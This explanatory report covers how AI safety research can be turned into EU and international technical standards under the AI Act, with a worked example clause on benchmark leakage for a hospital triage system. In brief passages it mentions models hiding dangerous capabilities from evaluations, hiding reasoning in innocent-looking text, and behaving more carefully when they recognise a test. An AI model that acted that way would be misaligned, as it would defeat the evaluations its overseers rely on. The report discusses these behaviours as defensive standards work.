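# Writing AI safety standards for the EU, the UK and the US

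## What a standard is and what gives it force

A technical standard is a written set of requirements or guidance for repeated use, such as how thick a cable's insulation has to be or what a company should record about its software's behaviour. Committees of experts write standards, and companies can normally choose whether to follow them, but governments rely heavily on them. According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislation under the "New Approach" has since 1985 set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, follows this pattern for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An organisation that wants AI safety research to change what companies do therefore has good reason to help write the standards.

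Article 9 of the Act requires risk management but leaves open how much risk is acceptable. The provider of a high-risk system (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must identify the foreseeable hazards, estimate them and take measures against them for as long as the system exists. Some risk always remains. According to paragraph 5, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the measures must be such that this residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, whether the risk must be acceptable to the company, to the hospital that buys the system or to the patient, or what unit to measure it in. It does give an order of preference: first design the risk out as far as is technically feasible, then control what is left, then inform and train the users. Paragraph 8 also requires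 testing against "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand but doesn't specify them, so the provider has to set them.

By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/915* (2023) allows at most 0.020 milligrams of lead per kilogram of powdered infant formula, and 0.010 in liquid formula. A laboratory measures the lead in a sample and compares it with the limit. Officials needed plenty of judgement to choose 0.020, but they exercised it once, for everybody. Some dried and diluted foods have no limit of their own. For these, the business has to supply and justify a conversion factor during an inspection, and if the inspecting authority thinks the factor inappropriate, the authority sets its own. Article 9 doesn't specify who decides in a disagreement like this.

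Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, in their explainer *Standard Setting* (2022, updated 2025), think it unlikely that experts could simply write the missing numbers for AI, because the Act covers too many kinds of system and nobody has the decades of experience with them that food chemists have with food. Bisconti and Galisai, in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), add a more basic reason, which is that the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is fine in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. They therefore propose that general AI standards prescribe methods and evidence, and that additional standards for medicine, transport and other sectors set the numbers.

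A general standard could still specify whose view of acceptability counts, who should sit on the panel that decides, when the provider has to consult the people affected, and which hazards any competent provider should have on its list. Most of these examples come from Pouget and colleagues. Legal scholarship has not settled what "acceptable" should mean. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still being negotiated, called the Commission's original approach unworkable and argued for taking reasonableness, costs and benefits into account. The final text narrows "any" residual risk to "relevant" residual risk but leaves "acceptable" undefined. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the word through a principle from British workplace safety, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A committee that wrote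 this interpretation into a standard would be deciding what counts as acceptable risk, which the legislature left open.

### What counts as a standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, quotes the slightly different international definition: a standard must rest on consensus and have the approval of a recognised body, and it may contain guidelines as well as rules.

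A law, by contrast, binds people whether or not they agreed to it. Official guidance is a public authority's account of how to read or apply the law, and the authority can issue it without a vote of national standards bodies. A code of practice is closer to a standard. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for instance, is a voluntary way for developers of AI models to show that they meet their duties, but it lacks the presumption of conformity (explained below), a legal advantage that the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. A company policy is the loosest of these documents, since the management that wrote it can rewrite it at any time.

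The bodies in the table below often come up in AI standards work, and membership is the most important thing to compare. CEN and CENELEC work by national representation, so a company or charity takes part through its country's standards body, whereas ETSI admits organisations directly. This difference matters legally because, under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide to accept a Commission request for a standard and to adopt the resulting standard.

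| Body | What it is | Who belongs | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN | European standards body for most fields | National standards bodies | European standards and technical specifications |
| CENELEC | Its counterpart for electrical technology | National electrotechnical committees | The same, for electrical technology |
| JTC 21 | Joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, founded in 2021 | National delegations and the experts they appoint | Draft European AI standards, including those for the AI Act |
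| ETSI | European body for telecommunications and digital technology | Companies, public bodies, universities and others, directly | European standards, specifications and reports |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | AI subcommittee of the two main international standards bodies | National standards bodies | International AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 |
| BSI | The UK's national standards body | Experts from industry, government and civil society sit on its committees | British Standards; the UK's votes and comments abroad |
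| NIST | Agency of the US Department of Commerce | Government staff; no voting membership | Voluntary frameworks and guidelines |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST's centre for testing AI and working with its developers | Government staff | Evaluations and voluntary guidance |
| ANSI | Private non-profit that coordinates American standardisation | Companies, associations, public agencies | Accreditation of standards developers; approval of American National Standards |

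In this report, a public standard is a standard or framework made in a recognised standards body or by a public authority, even if the recognised body is a private association. ANSI, for example, is a private organisation, but it represents the United States at ISO. It also houses the secretariat of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, according to the contact page of ISO/IEC (2024). CEN and CENELEC are also private associations, independent of the EU's institutions. A private standard is one that a company, industry group or certifier writes and controls outside recognised standards bodies and public authorities. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making* gives an example of industry control. Each company in this technology consortium has one vote, and a proposal passes with 75% of the votes, not counting abstentions.

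### Consensus, and which words count

The ISO/IEC rules for international committees (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process meant to take every party's view into account. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

When someone on a committee keeps objecting, the committee's leadership first decides whether the objection comes from an important enough part of the interests concerned. If it does not, the leadership records the objection and the work continues. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto. A small safety organisation therefore needs allies, because being right on the technical point does not by itself make its objection count as sustained opposition.

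Countries vote on a complete draft at a stage called the "enquiry". Under the international rules, the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have signed up to active work in the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 24 participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against, and four other countries vote in favour. The draft just meets the first condition but fails the second, because 8 of the 28 votes, almost 29%, are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without technical comments, so a country that dislikes a draft has to explain what is technically wrong with it. CEN and CENELEC have their own voting rules for European drafts.

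What a committee agrees on also matters less than where it puts it. Normative text states what a company must do to claim conformity with the standard. Informative text only explains or advises. Drafters mark the difference with their verbs, as Bisconti and Galisai set out: "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for permission and "can" for a possibility. Take two invented sentences about a system that reads medical scans:

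- "The provider shall set, before testing, the highest rate of missed tumours it will accept, and shall record the reasons."
- "The provider should consider asking patients what rate of missed tumours they would accept."

An auditor can fail a company for not meeting a standard's requirements, but the company can ignore its recommendations and still claim conformity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. A researcher's idea may inform readers if it appears in an informative annex, but it doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

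### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The presumption of conformity is the strongest tool EU law has for giving standards force. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's formal request to support an EU law. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the legal requirements it is meant to cover, it "cites" the standard by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission, the law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets those requirements, and the authorities must prove otherwise. If the Commission cited a risk management standard for the AI Act, for example, the provider of a system that screens job applicants could show an inspector that it had followed the standard. An inspector who still thought the residual risk unacceptable would have to make that case. A competitor could lawfully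 ignore the standard, but it would have to defend its own idea of "acceptable" from scratch. Most companies will not want to do that, so nearly all will follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

Lawmakers can also write a standard into the law by reference. The European Commission's food regulation limits arsenic to 0.15 milligrams per kilogram in white rice and 0.25 in husked or parboiled rice. It defines these terms by reference to Codex Standard 198-1995, from the international food standards programme, so rice importers have to follow the Codex definitions.

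Buyers, banks and insurers can also give a standard force by requiring it in their contracts. The European Union's standardisation regulation has an article on using technical specifications in public procurement, and public buyers in Europe do require standards. A ministry that orders a website, for example, can require it to meet EN 301 549, the European standard on accessible digital products. A supplier can refuse, but it will lose the contract. Shops that take card payments follow the card industry's private data security standard because their agreements with banks and payment companies oblige them to. An insurer can make fire cover for a warehouse conditional on sprinklers that meet a named standard.

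Certification lets buyers rely on an outside auditor, who checks a company against a standard and issues a certificate that customers can ask for. AI companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, but this is not enough for the AI Act. The European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system the Act requires, and has asked for a new one. According to the JRC, the underlying problem is that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act is about harm to individuals. A company could therefore be certified after judging whether risks are acceptable to itself, rather than to the people its AI might harm.

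Finally, a court can use a standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel* (1992), a case about a fall over a low balcony balustrade, the English Court of Appeal treated the British Standard on balustrade heights as strong evidence of sensible precautions, although it did not legally bind the hotel. A defendant who followed common practice can still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the trade did not supply them at the time.

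## Turning safety research into text a committee can adopt

To get research into a standard, somebody first has to notice that a draft lacks something, read the research on it, and decide how much of that research is settled. Then they have to rewrite the settled part as requirements, attach a test or a list of evidence, make sure the committee may legally copy the text, and submit it.

The AI Standards Lab specialises in this work. It began in March 2023 as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people from around the world work on research proposals in online teams. Koen Holtman, already an active member of JTC 21, led the team. According to AI Safety Camp, the team turned academic findings, mainly about risks from general-purpose AI, into draft text in a format suited to the AI Act's standards. They kept the text within the Act's scope but also meant it to reduce long-term and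 existential risks. Holtman and some outside collaborators could propose the text to the committee, so not everyone on the team needed a seat.

This division of labour suits the job because most of the hours go into reading and writing, and only submitting the text requires official standing. In December 2023, *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised for two or three analysts to write "risk checklists" for JTC 21, which would list sources of risk, the harms that can follow and the measures against them. The analysts would review the safety literature and convert it into the language of standards, using an internal style guide. The AI Standards Lab wanted strong technical writers with experience in a field such as machine learning or safety engineering, and they didn't have to live in the EU. It also planned to convert parts of an existing risk-management profile from researchers at Berkeley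 so that it wouldn't have to write everything from scratch.

### Finding what a draft lacks

Most people can't see the drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body. A researcher outside the committee therefore can't compare a draft with the literature until the public enquiry. By then, the committee has settled the document's structure and is less likely to welcome a new chapter.

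Committees sometimes advertise what they need. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports European experts in standardisation, carried a call for specialists to contribute accuracy and robustness requirements to a JTC 21 draft on trustworthy AI. A call like this names a topic, but outsiders don't learn from it what text the draft already contains.

The alternative is to publish text that any competent draft on the subject would need, so that committees can use it. The Lab did this with *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI. The catalogue describes its contents as self-contained text that drafters can insert directly into standards and codes of practice.

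### How the catalogue works

The survey covers the literature on how general-purpose models go wrong and what developers can do about it, from the collection of training data to the effects of AI on society. Its six authors mostly left out measures that ISO/IEC standards on AI management and information security already cover. They don't claim that their list of risks and measures is complete or that every risk on it matters equally.

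An entry has a type, a title and a short description, written much as a dictionary or an introductory textbook would put it. The type is either "risk source", meaning something that can give rise to a risk, or "risk management measure", meaning something that is supposed to lower one. Here are two entries in paraphrase:

- Risk source: *Limited coverage of capabilities evaluations*. Developers may test a model for dangerous capabilities before they decide whether to release it. The tests can miss capabilities that are hard to assess or too expensive to check. They can also miss a capability that the model has but doesn't show, because its safety training makes it refuse to answer.
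- Risk management measure: *Restrict web access during AI training*. Developers can let a system read web pages but not submit forms, or confine it to a local network. This can prevent it from overloading other people's websites, or from posting harmful content before they have trained it not to.

The second entry explains what restricting web access means but doesn't require it. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately separated "what is it?" from "when to use it?" and left the second question to regulators and standards writers. This also kept the catalogue neutral between legal regimes. Its vocabulary mostly follows the AI Act, but a British or American committee could use the same description and attach its own rule. Neutral text probably makes agreement easier too, since experts who disagree about whether companies must restrict web access can still agree on what it involves.

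The drawback is that the catalogue doesn't supply the requirement itself, the sentence with "shall" in it, which is the hardest part to write and the one people will argue over.

Copyright is a more mundane obstacle. According to the European Commission, the rights to exploit an expert's contribution pass to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of their members. Contributors may keep using their own text as long as this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work. But experts can't transfer rights they don't have. If an expert pastes in a paragraph from a journal article, the publisher may still own it, and the committee may not discover the problem for years.

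The Lab's authors therefore wrote the entries in their own words and placed them in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change them without credit. The rest of the paper mostly carries an open licence that requires attribution, which would be awkward in a standard because standards don't normally credit individual sentences. The catalogue's text also stays free for other committees to use, whatever CEN and CENELEC charge for the finished standard.

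### Which findings are settled enough

The Commission's standardisation request, as quoted in *Standardised bias?*, calls for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The request's definition, reproduced by Gipiškis and colleagues, bases the state of the art on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" that people in the field accept as good practice. The state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research that is still experimental.

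This test is difficult for AI safety research to meet. Bisconti and Galisai list immature evaluation practice among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. An important finding may be only a year old and rest on a handful of experiments on models that companies have since replaced. If the committee waits until the finding is consolidated, the standard will be out of date when it appears, but adopting the finding sooner may oblige thousands of companies to do something that turns out not to work.

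The catalogue deals with this by treating problems and remedies differently. Gipiškis and colleagues count all the risk sources they list as part of the state of the art, but label some of the measures "Experimental", meaning that they often have some effect in published tests but researchers don't yet understand their drawbacks well. One example is training that makes a model hard to modify for malicious purposes. The distinction is sensible, because a company that knows its tests can mislead shouldn't be able to ignore the problem just because nobody has a reliable fix.

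Treating every risk source as settled is generous. The entry on benchmark leakage, which happens when a model has seen the test questions in training, cites four works, but the entry on models that hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text cites only one. A committee member who wanted to keep the second entry out of a standard could argue that one paper is not a consolidated finding, and it would be hard to disagree.

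Evidence of what companies already do can help here, because the definition also refers to accepted practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which three contributors to the catalogue later worked on, compares the safety measures in a draft of the Code with what leading AI companies have committed to or already do. If several companies already use a measure, opponents will find it harder to dismiss as experimental. But a committee that relied only on such evidence would never require more than the industry had already chosen to do.

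The scope of the Commission's request for AI Act standards also limits what the Lab can contribute. The request covers high-risk systems but not the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. The JRC says the standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain such models. A finding about chatbots can therefore enter a European standard if it is relevant to a high-risk system built on a chatbot, such as a hospital's triage system.

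### Wording, and the Commission's checklist

Researchers' ordinary prose needs a lot of rewording before it can go into a standard. If a paper concludes that developers "should" test for leaked questions and a drafter copies the sentence, the standard contains only a recommendation. In a standard, "may" gives permission. The Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and JTC 21 changed this to "can exhibit" in the draft European risk management standard because no permission was intended. Safety papers often contain sentences like "fine-tuning may remove safeguards", which need the same correction.

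The Commission also has a checklist, which it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who review harmonised standards. For the AI Act the Commission has decided to rely on its own staff instead, but they will use the same list. They tried it out in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. As the European Commission summarises the relevant criteria:

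- The requirements should be coherent with EU law, and should neither interpret the law nor repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and should show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

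If a committee adopted the proposal to read "acceptable" risk as risk that is as low as reasonably practicable, the reviewers could object solely because the text interprets the term. A drafter has more room to specify how a provider should decide whether a risk is acceptable and document that decision.

Clear wording and honest wording can also conflict. A careful researcher might write that a safeguard "often helps, depending on the model", but this is useless as a requirement because a provider could cite it to justify almost anything. Words like "appropriate" and "adequate" have the same weakness. The drafter has to find a part of the finding that is well enough supported to state without qualification, and put the rest elsewhere.

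Reproducible tests of language models are hard to write because, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, changes as small as the spacing or capital letters in a prompt can shift a model's performance significantly. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same test instructions and reach opposite results. A usable test has to fix the model version, its settings and the exact prompts, or include enough variation that the effects of such details average out.

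The product criterion fits AI safety worst, because many measures that safety researchers want concern organisations rather than products, such as giving outside auditors early access to a model or choosing auditors without a conflict of interest. A requirement to employ five experienced testers would plainly concern the company's resources, not its product. A drafter could instead require that the system withstand a specified set of attacks, but this would cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of. It's not clear how strictly the Commission can apply the criterion to risk management, since Article 9 itself requires the provider to run a process. The draft European standard also has a clause headed "Competence of personnel".

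Findings also go out of date quickly. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the general problem as balancing detail and legal clarity against flexibility for new technology. One answer is to make the result and the evidence mandatory and describe current techniques in an informative annex or a separate document. The JRC expects something similar, with a few core standards that refer to other documents for detailed guidance. For example, benchmark creators can add unique strings of text to their files so that developers can find those files in training data and delete them. This technique might be obsolete in three years, but developers will still need to test systems on questions the systems haven't seen.

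### A worked example

Benchmark leakage is a good example because it is well established and easy to explain. If a model was trained on the test questions and answers, its score partly measures memorization. Gipiškis and colleagues describe several less obvious forms. For example, the training data can include a translated copy of the benchmark, which is harder to detect, or users can type the questions into a released model and the developer can then train it on their messages.

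Imagine a system, built on a language model, that sorts patients' messages to a hospital by urgency. Its worst mistake is to miss an urgent message. The clauses below are invented illustrations and come from no actual draft. A weak clause would be:

> Providers should take appropriate measures to reduce the effect of data contamination on test results.

Nobody on a committee would object to this, which is part of what is wrong with it. It is only a recommendation, "appropriate" can mean anything, and an inspector has nothing to check. A provider could run a public benchmark that the model had memorised, write a paragraph about the importance of clean data, and say that it had followed the clause. A verifiable version is longer:

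> 1. Before testing, the provider shall record the highest rate of missed urgent messages it will accept, with its reasons.
> 2. The provider shall test the system on at least 1,000 urgent messages dated after the training cut-off of every model in the system. It shall exclude any message that has been published or entered into a model whose developer can train on it.
> 3. The system passes if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its rate of missed urgent messages is no higher than the recorded limit.
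> 4. The provider shall keep the messages, their dates, the system's outputs, the model version and settings, and the calculation in its risk management file.

The training cut-off is the date of the newest data that a model learned from. The 95% condition reduces the risk of a bad system passing by luck. Suppose the provider's limit is 2%. In a test of 1,000 messages, a system can miss at most 12 and pass, even though 20 misses would be exactly 2%. A system whose true miss rate was 2% would have about a 4% chance of missing 12 or fewer. Its chance of missing 13 or fewer is above 5%, so a system that misses 13 fails.

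Suppose the system misses 4 urgent messages out of 1,000 on a public benchmark and 30 out of 1,000 on new messages. The provider can report the first figure under the weak clause, but has to use the second under the verifiable clause, and the system fails. The inspector doesn't need to prove that leakage caused the gap (perhaps the new messages were just harder), because the pass condition depends only on how the system handles messages it hasn't seen.

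The second clause does fairly well against the Commission's checklist. It sets a pass condition on a property of the product, an inspector can recalculate the result, and it doesn't interpret "acceptable", since the provider chooses the limit. But a good deal gets lost:

- The messages are only new once. To reproduce the result exactly, a second laboratory needs the same messages, but the more people handle them, the more likely they are to leak. If the laboratory collects its own messages, it is running a slightly different test.
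- The company that sells the triage system may have bought the language model from somebody else, and may not know the model's cut-off date or what happens to the text it sends. It can only comply if its supplier tells it.
- A large hospital group can collect 1,000 urgent messages much more easily than a start-up can. The number itself is a compromise between cost and precision, and no experiment shows that it is right.
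- An average hides rare cases. A system could pass with 12 misses even if all 12 came from patients with the same uncommon emergency.

The weak clause would have let careless providers, as well as thoughtful ones, deal with all of this in their own way. A drafter might therefore keep the firm requirement and add an informative note about rare conditions.

The clause would also fail if a model behaves more carefully whenever it recognises a test. New messages won't help if they arrive in a batch of 1,000, each one labelled. The tester would have to mix them into ordinary traffic, in the same format and at the same times of day, and compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour in an obvious test. Even then, a small difference could mean either that the model recognised the disguised test or that it behaves the same way everywhere. An inspector can't enforce "The system shall not behave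 differently when it recognises a test" without an agreed way to establish what the model recognises. For now, a drafter could probably require a disguised test and a record of the results, but would struggle to justify a pass mark.

### The draft European standard

JTC 21's draft standard supporting Article 9, prEN 18228, was out for enquiry in 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), applies to providers of any size and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the whole life of an AI system. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself, which avoids the mismatch that made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act.

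Much of the approach comes from product safety. Several definitions come from standards or guides for medical devices, including that of the risk management file, the set of records in which a provider documents its work. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider writes a policy and a plan, and sets criteria for which risks it will accept.
2. It describes what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then identifies the hazards.
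3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the risk with its criteria.
4. It reduces the risks, following an order of preference among measures, and checks that the measures work.
5. It evaluates what remains, first risk by risk and then overall.
6. After the system goes on the market, it collects and reviews information from use, and acts on it.

Testing has its own clause, with separate parts on the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The leakage requirement could go there or in a standard on accuracy. Because prEN 18228 covers all kinds of systems, a drafter would have to replace "urgent messages" with something general, such as "cases in which an error could cause serious harm". The provider would then decide which cases those are. The draft numbers its lines, so commenters can identify exactly which words to replace.

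A risk checklist like the Lab's clearly resembles Annex A, which gives examples of hazards and how they lead to harm. But Annex A is informative, so an inspector could at most ask why a provider overlooked a hazard it describes. A safety researcher who wants companies always to check for a certain risk would need to get a sentence into the clauses on hazard identification, where more people have a reason to resist it.

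The draft is most specific about process where Article 9 is vaguest, on acceptable risk. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and explains how over roughly four pages, with separate processes for individual risks and the overall risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels. It defines "objective evidence" as data that support the existence or truth of something, such as data from a measurement or test. This evidence can show that the triage system misses 1.2% of urgent messages, but it can't by itself establish that patients should accept a 2% miss rate. Another informative annex covers the use of objective evidence in setting the criteria.

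Gipiškis and colleagues argue that this decision combines technical and moral judgement, and that a company's engineers or managers shouldn't decide the moral part alone. They want an investigation into what society as a whole finds acceptable. Under prEN 18228, however, the provider has to set the threshold. Two companies with almost identical triage systems could set their limits at 2% and 5%, each with a documented process and supporting evidence, and both might be able to claim conformity with the same standard.

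## Taking a draft through the European procedure

Only people with a recognised role in JTC 21 can propose the clause about missed urgent messages. Other experts, the standards bodies of 34 countries and the European Commission then all get a chance to change it or have it removed.

### Getting a seat

Organisations usually take part through a national standards body. They join the mirror committee that follows JTC 21, normally for a fee, and help decide the country's comments and votes. The mirror committee can also appoint members as experts to JTC 21's working groups, which write the drafts. Pouget and colleagues point out that these experts must follow a code of conduct, under which they "work for the net benefit of the European community". They may therefore have to set aside their employers' preferences.

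Ideally an organisation has both an expert in the working group and a seat on the mirror committee. The expert can propose a sentence and defend it whenever somebody wants to change it, but has no vote. The mirror committee, which doesn't do the daily drafting, decides whether the country complains if the sentence is removed.

Four European stakeholder organisations can take part without joining a national committee, and the EU helps to fund them. The European Commission describes their roles in JTC 21, as of its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry:

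- Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group.
- The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness and takes part in technical discussions.
- ECOS, the environmental organisation, seems mostly to follow the work without joining in.

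A safety organisation could offer one of them text or expertise. For example, when JTC 21 circulated a working draft on reducing bias in March 2026, the ETUC proposed more guidance, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. But these organisations can't vote on the standard either. They told the Commission's evaluators that fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe, which makes sense because the national bodies hold the votes.

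A European association can also seek a liaison with the committee, which lets the association follow the work and contribute without a vote. This suits an association with members in several countries better than a small charity in a single country.

Finally, anybody can comment without having a seat during the enquiry, when national bodies make the complete draft available. The Greek body, for instance, put the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), on a public website. Comments go to the national body, whose mirror committee decides which ones to adopt as the country's own. This is by far the cheapest route, but the commenter can't be present when the working group decides what to do with the comment.

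### From the request to the Official Journal

| Stage | What happens | Who can change or remove a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission sets the subjects and a delivery date | The Commission and EU governments, who can leave a subject out |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text | Any expert can propose a change; the group settles it by consensus |
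| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on the complete draft | The working group, when it answers the comments |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the revised draft | Voters can suggest minor edits; a rejection sends the draft back to the experts |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | Nobody, until the next revision |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the standard with its request and the Act | The Commission can refuse to cite the standard but can't rewrite it |
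| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal | The Commission can restrict the citation, or later withdraw it |

The order in the table is a little too tidy, because the Commission also reviews drafts long before the final assessment.

The request determines what the committee must deliver. The Commission adopted its first request for AI standards, C(2023) 3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. In June 2025 it replaced that request with C(2025) 3871, which refers to the final law. An outsider can influence a request only by persuading the Commission, a government or an organisation the Commission consults. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but Pouget and colleagues say they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the deadline.

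Drafting is the best time to introduce something new, because the text is still easy to change and a working group that has nothing yet on a subject may welcome a ready-made clause. The group aims for unanimity, but consensus is enough to pass the draft on. Commission officials attend as observers (seven had registered by the time of the Commission's reply). They explain the Act and warn the experts about text that would later hinder citation. The Commission maintains that its officials don't write the standards, and that it has no power to interfere with technical content that fits the law and was developed according to the rules. But the Commission also decides on citation, so a working group must find its warnings hard to ignore.

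### Why controversial text disappears

National comments at the enquiry stage often conflict. Suppose the draft contains the triage clause, with its test on 1,000 urgent messages. One country wants 300 because its start-ups can't collect more, another wants 5,000 to catch rare emergencies, and a third objects to setting any number.

The working group can look for a compromise or reject some comments. Pouget and colleagues explain that a country may vote "no" at the formal vote if the experts reject its comment. If feedback at enquiry is very negative, the group may also have to rewrite large parts of the draft and hold a second enquiry. So the experts sometimes remove the disputed material.

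Changing "1,000 urgent messages" to "a sufficient number of cases" would end the disagreement between the three countries. The safety researcher who wrote the number will be unhappy, but no country is likely to reject a whole standard because one number is missing. People who object to a clause can threaten to block the standard, while its supporters have much less leverage because they usually want the standard to pass.

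If a clause is deleted, the finished standard may no longer cover everything the Commission requested. The Commission may then refuse to cite the standard, or companies may get no presumption of conformity for the missing subject. A contributor can make a clause harder to delete by tying it to a specific item in the request, because the working group would then have to explain the gap to the Commission. This probably protects the subject better than the wording, since a vague phrase such as "a sufficient number of cases" would still look like coverage unless the reviewers objected to it.

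It's too late to introduce new ideas by the time of the formal vote. Once the standard passes, every member of CEN and CENELEC must make it a national standard without alteration, as CEN-CENELEC states at the front of its drafts. This includes countries that voted against it.

### EN 18286, the first to get through

The first AI Act standard to complete the procedure was EN 18286, on quality management systems. A quality management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and records with which a company makes sure that it does its work properly. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. The standard's progress was as follows:

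- **30 October 2025:** CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry. It closed early in 2026, and the working group then went through the comments.
- **11 June 2026:** The formal vote closed, according to the record in iTeh's online standards catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported the approval and expected the Commission to cite the standard later in the year.
- **July 2026:** CEN and CENELEC published the standard, as they announced on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).
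- **14 October 2026:** The standard became applicable under the AI Act, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, a month after the vote closed. The difference may be due to ratification, a formal step that follows the vote. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported.

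From enquiry to citation, EN 18286 took just under a year, but almost three and a half years had passed since the first request.

The Commission can restrict a citation, for example by excluding a clause it finds inadequate. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that providers who implement EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and mentions no restriction. Its summary is only one paragraph long and could easily omit a restriction, so a provider should check the Commission's decision before relying on any particular clause.

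The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Annex ZA of the enquiry draft matched the draft's contents to the relevant requirements of the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 may be able to show that it has proper procedures for design changes, suppliers and serious incidents, but it has to show separately that its triage system doesn't miss too many urgent messages.

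The quality management standard is also a better place than most for research about how companies should behave. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements on products are preferable to requirements on organisations, but Article 17 itself requires companies to organise their work. The enquiry draft had clauses on competence, supply chains, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A proposal that developers should report certain failures to somebody independent would fit more naturally there than in a standard on accuracy. But a quality management standard can't make up for a bad test, since a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

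The draft also shows how much depends on where text is placed. Its longest discussion of consulting people about their fundamental rights is in Annex A, which is informative. Another list of useful measures, including review by independent experts and consultation with rights authorities, is in a note to the definition of "verification", where the wording is only that verification "can include" them.

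### Why ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't enough

European committees usually try to build on international standards, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards to keep out foreign goods. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for AI management, and adopting it could have saved JTC 21 a lot of work.

The European Commission ruled it out for Article 17 because its objective and its concept of "risk" differ fundamentally from the Act's.

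International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants with foreign names, a company thinking in terms of its objectives may ask whether the rejections could damage its reputation or lose it customers, and conclude that they probably won't. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody finds out about it.

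ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but they then feed the results into a management system built around their own objectives.

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also counts customers' expectations, according to a note in the draft. A hospital might be very pleased with a cheap and fast triage system, but its satisfaction wouldn't count towards quality under the EN 18286 definition.

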